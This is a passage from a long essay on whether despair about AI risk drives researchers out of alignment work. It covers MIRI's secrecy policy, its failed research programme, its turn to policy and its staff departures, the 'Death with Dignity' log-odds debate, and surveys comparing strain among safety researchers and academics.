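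The situation she meant was a job that required her to think about terrible possibilities, at an institute where she mostly couldn't talk about them. MIRI's staff discussed futures in which AI causes suffering on an enormous scale, and she was supposed to consider them when thinking about strategy. People also discouraged her from talking to critics who might have told her that she was less dangerous than she feared.

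As Taylor remembered one conversation, Soares told her that the pieces needed to build AGI probably already existed, that it would be dangerous to tell her how they fitted together, and that she was capable of working it out herself. She thought this was a ridiculous thing to expect of her, and alarming if he meant it. Soares later replied that he had not meant to call the idea likely, and had not believed that either of them would produce a workable design. Taylor added his correction to her essay but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

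Nobody can establish the cause of an illness from forum posts written four years afterwards, and drugs, lost sleep, secrecy and fear could all have contributed. The selection claim depends on what Taylor believed when she left, not on what caused the illness. She expected AGI later than MIRI's leaders did, and none of the participants disputes this. Orthonormal, who left at about the same time, took a middle position and would not have been much surprised if AGI arrived soon or if it didn't.

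MIRI's best-documented early departure is therefore the opposite of what the selection claim predicts. A sceptic about short timelines left and the people most convinced of them stayed, so the institute probably became more uniform, as Schneider's theory of organisations would predict. Two departures are too few to establish a pattern, and expecting longer timelines is different from expecting a slow takeoff, on which Taylor gives no opinion. Her case does show that people can suffer from a frightening forecast without accepting it. Her views on timelines became easier to find after she left, because she published work on AI forecasting.

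### The decision to stop publishing

MIRI extended its secrecy to most of its research in 2018. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that this research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because publication would make AI safer.

Soares still sounded committed to the research, although MIRI's publication count alone would have suggested that a group of pessimists had disengaged. He described MIRI's goal as difficult but possible, reported that nobody on the team expected the new research to fail soon, and invited software engineers to apply for jobs. The team hoped to find a new foundation for AI that people could understand and direct from the start. This foundation would replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments developers use to train neural networks,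 because Soares thought systems built that way would be too opaque to align.

Soares argued for secrecy largely because it is hard to predict what an idea will lead to. He gave the example of interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks an upper and a lower limit for each number instead of a single value. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, he thought, everyone should have them. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the invention of systems that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do so by itself. Soares did not know which of the two MIRI's discoveries would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

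He also believed that secrecy helped people think. Researchers had been avoiding new ideas in case they proved dangerous, and they reported thinking more broadly in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Taylor, who had left by then, had found the earlier secrecy a severe strain. The two reports could both be accurate, because secrecy may free some researchers from worry while isolating others.

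Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to hire, raise money, get useful criticism and work with outsiders, and he expected to face most of these difficulties in full. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saw some value in the experiment. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), he said it would at least give others some data on what happens when an AI research organisation adopts such a policy.

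The policy may also have affected what other researchers believed. Soares wrote that MIRI was no longer trying to influence the wider field and was "simply and only" trying to make progress on alignment. Explaining its thinking to outsiders had stopped being a priority. Christiano published his case for slow takeoff the same year, so people entering the field from then on could read a new argument for that view while the main institution on the other side had largely stopped taking part in the debate. In 2021 a commenter defending MIRI under Soares's reply to Taylor wrote that it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years". That was an exaggeration, since MIRI researchers kept publishing some mathematical work and Yudkowsky was active on Twitter.

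These quiet years are the best evidence in MIRI's history for the idea that the field's opinion changed because believers in fast takeoff dropped out of view. But most of them hadn't left, and they had gone quiet because they were cautious and busy, not because they despaired. No one measured how much newcomers' opinions depended on what MIRI published.

### The main research push fails

In December 2020 MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky believed in it enough to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult alignment looked, and that people in that position do better to give up and try something else.

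This is close to the reasoning that the exit claim attributes to pessimists, except that Soares used it to justify abandoning a project, not the field. He and Yudkowsky began looking for another plan. They thought most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other people were unpromising too. Their pessimism looks more like a forecast than a symptom of burnout, because MIRI's leaders had been saying for years that the problem was extremely hard, including in 2018, when they were excited about their work.

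A shortage of money wasn't the reason. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, the year Möhn gave up for lack of funding. Open Philanthropy alone had given MIRI $4.38 million, and MIRI decided not to hold a winter fundraiser.

The failure led some staff to leave MIRI. In its statement, MIRI said that a number of people were "departing MIRI for different work" because the institute was moving away from the kind of research that suited them. Others tried to rescue the old project or turned to new experiments. MIRI did not say how many people left, who they were or whether their new work still concerned AI. These departures would be the most useful to know about, because they fell between 2015 and 2022 and followed directly from a loss of hope. But MIRI described only Soares's and Yudkowsky's loss of hope. Some of the staff may have shared it, and others may have wanted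 to carry on.

MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while its leaders reconsidered their strategy. Its annual spending fell about 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. Its leaders also started explaining their views again, in long written discussions with researchers who disagreed with them. In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* and the "Death with Dignity" post, which set off a wide argument about despair. *Occupational Infohazards* quotes Soares as saying in late 2021 that he knew of no plan with much hope of achieving a very good future.

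### Despair at the top

In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, had replaced Soares as head of the institute. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chaired the board. In a comment on the change, Soares wrote that "morale has been low" in recent years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful ways forward. He added that this had improved somewhat over the previous year, as growing public awareness of AI opened new political possibilities.

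When a reader asked about the remark, Bourgon said that most people at MIRI were pretty pessimistic about humanity's chances, and that for most of them the situation had come to feel more dire over the past few years. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost faith in the research they had cared about most and had found nothing to replace it. They also "wear their despair on their sleeve", and Bourgon thought that so much open despair from both its chief executive and its founder had been rough for the institute. He hoped to be better at motivating the staff.

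As the new head, Bourgon had some reason to emphasise what he would do differently. But he was publicly criticising the two most influential people at his own institute, and he had handled much of its daily management for about seven years. His comment is therefore good evidence that the leaders' despair made MIRI a harder place to work, though he didn't say that anyone resigned because of it.

### From research to politics

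In January 2024 MIRI published a new strategy (MIRI, 2024). Bourgon wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now probably put policy and public communication before research. Its main objective was an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood far better what they were doing.

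The explanation was partly declining hope in technical work and partly that MIRI's staff had become less pessimistic about politics. After the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than the staff had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the staff as more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to slow or halt AI development. Bourgon thought that efforts to bring this about were very unlikely to work, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

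Some of the staff disagreed with the strategy. Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired to manage its research, added a dissenting note to it. She thought that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. MIRI's researchers also disagreed about timelines. When MIRI polled most of them in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, but one said 52. Despite the pressure to conform that Taylor experienced in 2017, evidently not everyone with long timelines had to leave.

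A larger departure followed in June 2024, when MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, was leaving to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

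The decision puzzled some readers. One asked why MIRI, if it wanted governments to halt AI to buy time, was dropping people who would use that time to work on alignment. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders as a group had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that the employee still thought the world was better off with such research. Another commenter had at first thought the decision was a serious mistake, but changed their mind after speaking to the team. This commenter thought the researchers would do better in an institution that believed in their work, and was helping them set one up.

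Abram Demski, one of the researchers, gave his account in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. The discussions that ended with the team's removal had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs had taken up much of it since. For his own "sanity & happiness" he had mostly stopped worrying about funding, opened a page where readers could support him directly, and gone back to his research.

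The employers' pessimism certainly ended jobs here. The institute's leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time, but Demski wanted to continue it, even unpaid. The announcement doesn't include the team's views on how fast takeoff would be. If this departure changed the balance of opinion inside MIRI at all, it probably removed people who were more hopeful about technical work.

### Where the leavers went

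The public record names few of the people who left MIRI, and often leaves out their reasons.

| Who left | When | What came next | Reason on record | Timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser, executive director | 2015 | Research at GiveWell | None given | Not stated |
| Jessica Taylor, researcher | 2017 | Published AI forecasting work and accounts of MIRI | None given directly; disagreed about timelines and secrecy | Longer than the leaders' |
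| "Orthonormal", colleague of Taylor's | 2017 | Not stated | None given | Open to both near and distant AGI |
| Unnamed staff on the failed project | From late 2020 | "Different work" | MIRI was changing direction | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, researcher | After 2020 | Alignment research at Anthropic | None given | Not stated |
| Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski | 2024 | Independent research | Leaders doubted that the work would pay off in time | Not stated |

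Hubinger, who backed Coxon in 2026, was still publishing alignment research from MIRI in 2020. Someone like him who moves from MIRI to Anthropic is still working in the field. Garrabrant and Demski, who also left MIRI, remain in the field too, as long as they can cover their living costs.

Nobody in the table is on record as leaving because alignment seemed hopeless. If anyone did leave for that reason, they were most likely among the unnamed staff of 2020.

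### Giving up on alignment research without leaving

Soares and Yudkowsky are the two people at MIRI who best fit the description of a researcher who lost hope in alignment. Soares shares Yudkowsky's view that enhancing human intelligence should come before technical alignment. Both men responded by changing what they worked on, which is redirection rather than exit. A count of people doing technical alignment research would no longer include either of them, and at least one set of interviews with safety researchers included nobody from MIRI. But other researchers were hearing from both men more than they had for years.

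The institute was also growing again. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, and it planned to hire more people in 2025 for communications and for research on how governments could control AI. That year Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

MIRI withdrew from public argument in 2017 and 2018, while its leaders were excited about their research. They started writing for other researchers again in 2021, after that research had failed, and began addressing the general public in 2023, when they had almost no hope left in technical solutions. This order of events does not fit well with the claim that despair silenced the believers in fast takeoff.

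## The argument over whether despair should change what one does

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published the "Death with Dignity" post on LessWrong. He wrote as if MIRI had a new strategy of helping humanity die with dignity, because it was almost certain to lose to AI. The date confused many readers. A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the only jokes were the title and the last answer, in which Yudkowsky assures an anxious questioner that the whole post is an April Fool's prank. His pessimism and his advice on how to live with it were sincere. But MIRI had no such strategy, and its researchers didn't all share his forecast. Of the five who had answered a survey a year earlier, three put the chance of failure at 66% or 70%.

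*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* restates the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve. People who care about humanity's survival, but think nothing they do has a decent chance of securing it, often do nothing, and lie in bed depressed or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures. They could escape this by changing their psychology, which is very hard, or by changing their beliefs, which many people call hope. Yudkowsky recommended changing the goal instead. Humanity either survives or it doesn't, but a person can always raise its chances by a little more or a little less, and he called each such gain "dignity".

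Yudkowsky distrusted hope because a comforting false belief distorts other beliefs. Someone who can't face the odds may assume that one helpful thing will happen, and plan only for the world in which it does. Doing this once may be reasonable, but a person who relies on three independent events, each with a 10% chance, is planning for one world in a thousand. Yudkowsky also worried that desperate people would talk themselves into lying or worse. He replied that extreme schemes wouldn't save the world either, so there was no reason to give up one's ethics for them.

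### Measuring a gain in log odds

Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity in log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Using natural logarithms, they are 0 when p is 50% and about −4.6 when p is 1%. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) describes this scale as stretching out the probabilities near zero and one. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log odds, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

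One alignment researcher disagreed with most of the post's factual claims but liked the scale because it lets optimists and pessimists agree on how useful a piece of work is. Suppose a spectacular breakthrough lowers one person's estimate of the risk of doom from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first person would say the risk had halved, and Yudkowsky would say it had hardly changed. But the first person's odds of survival would have gone from 4:1 to 9:1 and Yudkowsky's from 1:99 to 1:49, so both would think the odds had slightly more than doubled. Another reader imagined two survivors of a plane crash swimming west towards land. One thinks the shore is just over the horizon and the other thinks it is a thousand miles away, but they can agree on how far they have swum and which way to go.

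The disagreement returns when one converts log odds back into probabilities. A small gain in log odds raises the probability of survival by roughly that gain multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of survival. This factor is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after a gain of 0.1 in log odds | Difference in percentage points |
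|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 0.86 |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 |

The same work therefore looks about 25 times less valuable to someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 1% or 99% than to someone who puts it at 50%. If people chose their careers on this basis alone, both extreme pessimists and extreme optimists would leave the field, though most of the optimists would presumably never have joined.

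The calculation assumes that a given piece of work adds the same amount of log odds whoever is right about the risk. The researcher who liked the scale gave a simple model in which this is true. In that model, humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some unknown threshold, and the uncertainty about quality follows a bell-shaped distribution called the logistic. Better research moves the whole distribution up, which raises the log odds by the same amount wherever the threshold is, and optimists and pessimists differ only about the threshold. If the distribution were normal, which has thinner tails, the even-odds researcher's work would look about 15 times as valuable as the pessimist's instead of 25.

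Some readers objected that nobody should maximise log odds as a goal in itself. For example, a coin toss might leave humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The average is 0.55%, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But averaging the log odds gives the equivalent of only about 0.3%, so someone maximising expected log odds would refuse the toss. They might even avoid learning how bad things were, because the news could lower their log odds on average. A defender replied that log odds were meant only as a short-term guide for someone who expects many more opportunities. A sensible gambler bets only part of their money and refuses a 51% chance of doubling all of it at a 49% risk of losing everything. The defender agreed that the probability itself, not the log odds, matters over the long term.

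That concession matters for anyone thinking of quitting, because choosing a career is a long-term decision. Counting dignity may help a pessimist keep working through the week, but someone deciding whether to stay needs to go back to the last column of the table.

### Is a tenth of a point worth a career?

Even a gain of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of success would save about eight million of the eight billion people alive, in expectation. Suppose one researcher's whole career contributes a thousandth of the gain. The career is then worth about 8,000 lives to a pessimist who puts the chance of success at 1%, and about 200,000 to a colleague who puts it at 50%. Few other jobs save 8,000 people. Ruby, who writes on LessWrong, reasons similarly in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), arguing that even a small chance of success has enormous expected value because the future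 is so valuable. The weak point is the thousandth, which is invented. A researcher who has lost faith in the field's methods may think the true contribution is nearer to zero, in which case the career would save few lives in expectation, even with everyone's life at stake.

Pessimism also lowers the value of most alternatives. One reader of "Death with Dignity" remarked that if everyone was going to die soon, the years of healthy life they thought they were buying for others were worth only about 40% of what they had supposed. The value of any project that pays off only if humanity survives is proportional to p, the probability of survival. The value of alignment work is proportional to p(1 − p), so its value relative to such a project is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.99 for someone who puts p at 1%, 0.5 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%. Pessimists therefore have more reason than anyone else to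 stay in alignment rather than move to another long-term project.

Pessimism does strengthen the case for things that bring benefits soon. A commenter on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby's earlier post of April 2022, thought the dignified thing was to quit one's job and enjoy the sunshine while it lasted. In 2025 Ruby concluded, more mildly, that a person in the middle of the curve, where effort makes the most difference, should work more and play less, while a person at the bottom shouldn't sacrifice quite so much of the present. Ruby put the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5% but felt that a good person wouldn't retire to the countryside on those odds. Ruby's reasoning therefore supported shorter hours, which is disengagement at most, but not exit.

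Pessimism by itself gives no reason to move from technical research to politics either. The factor p(1 − p) reduces the gain from every route to survival equally, so it cancels out when someone compares two of them. A pessimist should switch only if the other work would add more to the log odds of survival. MIRI gave a reason of this kind for its turn to policy.

Few people seem to decide how to live by this arithmetic. In 2014 a newspaper reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He took over MIRI the following year and ran it until 2023. He was more hopeful for a time in between, but the 5% forecast did not stop him from starting.

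### "Dignity" and its critics

Much of the criticism accepted Yudkowsky's odds, at least for the sake of argument, and attacked his choice of words. In one much-praised reply, the writer said that helping humanity to die with dignity amounted emotionally to giving up. The writer wanted an absurdly luxurious future rather than dignity, and expected to fight harder for it.

The forum user landfish made the case at length in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The title comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing for small gains, so a good player works out which unlikely cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will come. Landfish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a better name. Internet searches for "dying with dignity" turn up terminally ill patients choosing to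 end their lives, and landfish pictured such a patient as peaceful but no longer fighting. The card player knows they will probably lose too, but is still looking for a way to win.

Several commenters thought the new name would bring back the error Yudkowsky was trying to prevent. Card players know what is in their deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. Someone who believes only one out remains may take terrible risks for it and ruin others they never noticed. One commenter recommended imagining someone screaming this in your face until you believe it. Another thought a hundred people, each playing to a different out, would probably work against each other. Landfish answered that the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than people making dangerous ones. The critic replied that a plan that does great damage is much easier to carry out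 than one that solves alignment, so a few reckless people could outweigh the good.

Landfish had some evidence that despair was reducing the effort going into the field. The day before, a leading alignment researcher had said that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Landfish was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was. One reader reported that "Death with Dignity" had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on coping with it. *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech given at a community winter solstice later that year, included the line "I hate the death with dignity framing" and sided with Christiano and other well-known researchers.

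The post also brought people into the field. One reader wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they now saw that the experts had no solution, and another said they had changed the direction of their life. Within two weeks, Ruby noted that people were deciding to enter the field, though impressive new results from AI laboratories had appeared at the same time and may have had as much to do with it. It is unknown whether the field lost more researchers than it gained because of the post. Anyone counting the people despair drove out should also count those it recruited, who may have been unusually pessimistic too.

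Other readers complained that they had no way to judge whether Yudkowsky was right. One layperson understood from the forum that they were going to die and ought to quit their job and borrow money for a degree in machine learning. Others replied that grants were available and that many useful jobs didn't require such a degree. One commenter called Yudkowsky a pessimistic outlier even among safety researchers and saw little reason to defer to him over Christiano. This commenter had the impression that the typical view on LessWrong had moved from "pretty worried" to pessimistic, meaning above a 40% chance of disaster, but was still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky's.

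A researcher whom MIRI had once supported later made a wider accusation, writing that when MIRI gave up on its main research, many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. The researcher added that MIRI's extreme pessimism naturally makes people think they are doomed anyway if MIRI is right, so they may as well assume it is wrong. There is some sense in this reasoning, since effort matters most in worlds where success is possible. But it lets people work as if takeoff will be slow and alignment manageable without being persuaded of either. Anyone judging the field's beliefs from its research would then wrongly conclude that researchers had come to believe both.

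### Which came first, the hopelessness or the depression?

One writer who advises people in AI safety claims that their burnout and depression usually come from lack of hope, not overwork. The writer bases this on personal experience of people who took weeks or months off and came back with exactly the same problem. The writer adds that if the problem is hopelessness, meditation, exercise and medication probably won't fix it either.

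Since depression also causes hopelessness, the writer suggests two checks. The first is whether the person feels hopeless about most plans or only about AI safety, since hopelessness about most plans is probably a symptom. The second is the order of events. Someone who gave AI safety poor odds for years while feeling fine should look elsewhere for the cause of a new depression. These checks are sensible but not conclusive, because a forecast that someone bore easily for years may become unbearable after a bereavement or a bad year at work, in which case both the forecast and the event are causes.

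The writer advises people who calmly conclude that their work is too unlikely to help to stop doing it. This is the plainest statement in the advice literature that despair can be a good reason to leave a job. For people who still think the work is worth trying despite the long odds, the writer recommends choosing projects they enjoy for their own sake, spending a minute or so a day imagining success, and finding more hopeful company. The writer also suggests asking hopeless friends to talk less about their hopelessness for a while.

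In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby accepts only two legitimate ways to change a painful emotion, making one's beliefs more accurate or changing the world. Ruby compares the feeling to having a terminally ill relative, except that the illness affects everyone, including Ruby's infant daughter. Ruby's method, adapted from acceptance-based therapies, is to let the grief stay while carrying on with meals, music and work. Ruby accepts that predicting doom can bring on depression and that depression makes every forecast more pessimistic, and so tries to keep checking the forecast both when depressed and when not. Ruby is also tempted to round a high p(doom) up to certainty, because uncertainty is tiring and bad news hurts less when one expects the worst.

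People who follow Ruby's advice would go on saying that things look terrible. If people instead follow the other writer and ask pessimistic friends to keep quiet, the community's conversation would become more cheerful even though nobody had left or changed their mind. This is the "silence" in the earlier table of departures, though here the motive is kindness.

### Treating AI risk as an emergency

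People had told Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, that they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (July 2022), she argued that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but not someone who has a year. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage has good reason to work long hours at a mind-numbing job. Without a reliable plan, she argued, it is better to stay healthy, curious and generally capable, because those qualities will be useful whatever the solution turns out to be.

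Salamon thought the greatest danger from AI could come within a couple of years or after more than thirty. She relied more on her second test because she believed nobody had an accurate map of how to make AI safe. She thought most of the people exhausting themselves on one path might contribute as much, even within five years, by building general abilities. She mentioned people who had burned themselves out on more or less random machine learning internships. Many others had told her that effective altruism or AI safety had left them unable to have serious hobbies. She opposed giving up romance or children for the cause.

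She argued for rest from a pessimist's premise. The less anyone knows about how to solve alignment, the less there is to gain by ruining one's health for it. But her argument is not a reason to leave, and she was happy for people to push themselves at work that excited them.

One commenter thought Salamon separated AI from ordinary life too sharply, because parents who want their children to reach college have an ordinary reason to worry that AI will kill the children first. Another said that the burnout they had seen came from bad working conditions, or from promises of support and community that were not kept. Someone else replied that they had sometimes heard people use the emergency as an excuse for not fixing such conditions. If that is common, belief in doom harms employees through their managers' decisions as well as through their own fears.

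In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote that RAND Corporation employees who planned American nuclear strategy didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thought their view was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. Even so, he argued that a small but real risk of nuclear war shouldn't radically change how people live unless their actions affect the risk. In the case of AI, safety researchers are among the few people to whom that exception might apply.

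More recently, the discussion has moved away from how likely doom is. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Spencer Greenberg accepted that the risks may be enormous but argued that fear prepares people for short bursts of action rather than years of effective work. On this view, constant alarm is unhelpful even for someone whose forecast is correct.

Elias Schmied went further in June 2026 with *a simple argument for trying less hard*. He argues that people who work on the long-term future are often unsure whether they are doing good or harm, so they need to watch their own reasoning closely. Trying very hard biases that reasoning towards justifying the goal and leaves less time to question it, so other things being equal, they should try less hard. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who thinks most work touching policy has a high chance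 of being harmful, and that even alignment research influences policy by showing how tractable the problem looks.

Schmied contrasts the argument with Salamon's uncertainty, which comes from thinking that alignment is very hard. *a simple argument for trying less hard* is meant to persuade people who don't think alignment is that hard. It would apply to an optimist at a large AI company as much as to Yudkowsky. Schmied doesn't claim to know how much weight the argument deserves, and allows that the case for trying harder might outweigh it. One reader pointed out that people who are already distorting the evidence will distort this argument too. Still, the argument gives researchers a reason to cut their hours that has nothing to do with despair, so shorter hours are weak evidence that a researcher has lost hope.

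### Being told you are not good enough

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, written in late 2022 by a student who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment, offered a rival explanation of burnout. The student had recently been crying over the approaching end of everything, but was bothered by a post advising people to stay in alignment research only if they were good enough at it, and otherwise to work on buying time. In the student's view, the community treated ability as fixed and thought others could measure it after a year. The student thought that living among people who constantly hint that you aren't good enough, and can't become so, was probably a large cause of burnout, though not the only one.

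The author had only heard that burnout was common in the Bay Area and didn't know whether it was worse than elsewhere. The comments contain better evidence that the judgements were harsh. At a CFAR workshop in 2015, a senior member of the community told one participant that they were probably not smart enough for alignment. By then the participant had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged the participant, who stayed. Two years later the senior member admitted being wrong.

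Critics of the essay answered that medicine, the army and academic research all filter people ruthlessly, and that bad alignment work can do harm. They argued that if a few exceptional people produce most of the value, and nobody knows how to train more of them, it is reasonable to search for them. Others replied that those fields are seldom so blunt, and that people who hear "you might not be smart enough" rule themselves out too early.

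The one commenter who had left drew the opposite lesson to the author's. They had fallen below the bar, wished they had given up sooner, and thought they would have been better off if the career guides had told people like them not to try. They were now happier in a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. They blamed the guides for considering what was good for the cause and not for the reader.

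Another commenter explained how fear of doom and fear of inadequacy reinforce each other. People who believe the world is ending feel like traitors if they take a day off or do any other work. If they also believe they aren't good enough, working brings them no relief. Either belief alone leaves a way out, because people who only think they are mediocre can find another job, and people who only think the world is ending can at least throw themselves into trying to save it. The writer at Coefficient Giving, who kept abandoning projects that seemed too small for the problem, sounds caught in much the same way.

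If the student is right, burnout mainly affects newcomers and people whom the community ranks low, whatever they think about takeoff. Their opinions were also the least likely to be on record before they left. The commenter who left mentions neither a p(doom) nor a view of takeoff.

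## How common strain is, and whether it is special to this field

The student who called the alignment community culturally broken had only heard that burnout was common there. In 2026 a team led by Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, tried to measure the problem. Greenberg discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling large global problems.

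Each question was answered by about 60 to 110 people, because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway through. Most respondents were 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Some worked on AI and other existential risks, and others worked on animal welfare or on building the effective altruism community. Greenberg's figures combine these groups, so there is no separate figure for AI safety.

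The team gave respondents a list of psychological challenges and asked which they faced in their work. The median respondent ticked six. The most common was difficulty switching off (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough and of having got in by mistake (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%). About half (52%) said these challenges at least moderately harmed their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, and most were functioning, though with difficulty.

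The 45% would have a margin of error of 9 to 13 percentage points even if a sample of this size were random, and this one wasn't. People who are struggling have more reason to fill in a survey about mental health, which probably raises the figures. People who had already left because of strain were less likely to be asked, which lowers the figures, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The closest measure of despair is the 29% who reported hopelessness or depression, which is lower than the forum arguments might lead one to expect. If the same people answered both questions, despair also can't explain all of the 45% who had considered leaving or cutting back. At least 16% of respondents, more than a third of those who had considered it, did not report hopelessness or depression. The team combined the two into one option because they often occur together, so the share who were hopeless specifically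 about AI must be smaller than 29%. On the other hand, someone with a p(doom) of 90% who is not distressed would have no reason to choose that option.

Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the team had given them no way to report that the work had improved their mental health. Hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems before they started. People like this have a reason to stay, because quitting might bring the hopelessness back.

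Rodriguez also spoke to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described clients who live in a permanent low-level state of emergency. They said that burnout becomes more common the longer people do the work, and that some clients grow hopeless as they realise the problem is harder than they had thought. This is roughly the process the exit claim describes, but the therapists gave no numbers and see only people who want help.

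### Are academics any happier?

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum soon pointed AI safety researchers to the survey. The writer assumed that the AI safety respondents were at least as badly off as the rest, but hadn't checked. They had an AI model estimate how much of its output the field loses to mental health problems. The estimate, 6% to 7%, depends on the same assumption.

One commenter from outside the field doubted that the strain was unusual. They thought AI safety had recreated an ordinary high-pressure workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, and that it was flattering for people to blame their distress on the exceptional importance of their work. To support this, the commenter had a GPT model look for similar figures on early-career academics, most of whom do not study existential risks.

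| Challenge | Greenberg's respondents | Academics | What the academic figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% of PhD students | Ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students | Frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% of postdocs | Symptoms above a screening threshold in the past two weeks |
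| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% of postdocs | Symptoms above a screening threshold in the past two weeks |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers near Berlin | Severe or very severe loneliness, during the pandemic |
| Leaving | 45% considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs | Considered leaving research over work-related mental health, during the pandemic |

The numbers in almost every row measure different things, even though they look similar. Someone can worry about work–life balance without having trouble switching off in the evening, and severe loneliness is a much stricter criterion than ticking "loneliness" on a list. The form of a question can also change the answers a lot. In Greenberg's survey, 22% ticked fear of death on the list, but about 9% mentioned it when they described their challenges in their own words.

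The 51% comes from a survey of more than 7,600 postdocs in 93 countries, which Nature ran in June and July 2020. Six in ten thought the pandemic had damaged their career prospects. Universities were freezing recruitment, and some respondents described having job offers withdrawn or being unable to travel to take them up. The postdocs had also chosen to take part, after the organisers advertised the survey on the journal's website and by email (*Nature Postdoc survey hints at long-term impact of pandemic*, 2020). The two surveys also asked different questions. Greenberg's 45% includes people who had only thought about cutting their hours, so the share who had considered leaving altogether could be much lower.

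The commenter credited the figures for anxiety and depression to the *Nature* survey, but they come from a much smaller study, *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy*, in which Lo, Park and colleagues (2024) surveyed postdocs in Massachusetts in 2022. They kept 117 of 245 responses, after removing unfinished and ineligible ones and 39 that looked fraudulent. They screened for anxiety with two questions about how often in the past two weeks a postdoc had felt nervous or been unable to stop worrying. Each answer scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 3 or more counted as symptoms of an anxiety disorder. They screened for depression in the same way, and one of the two questions was about feeling "down, depressed or hopeless".

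Greenberg's two questionnaires on anxiety and depressive disorders are a closer match for a screening test than the list of challenges, which is not comparable. Very few people seemed to qualify as having either disorder. Taken at face value, this would mean that people working on existential risk and animal welfare are healthier than the postdocs, the opposite of what both sides of the forum argument assumed. But Greenberg gave no percentage for "very few", and a stricter questionnaire could explain the whole difference.

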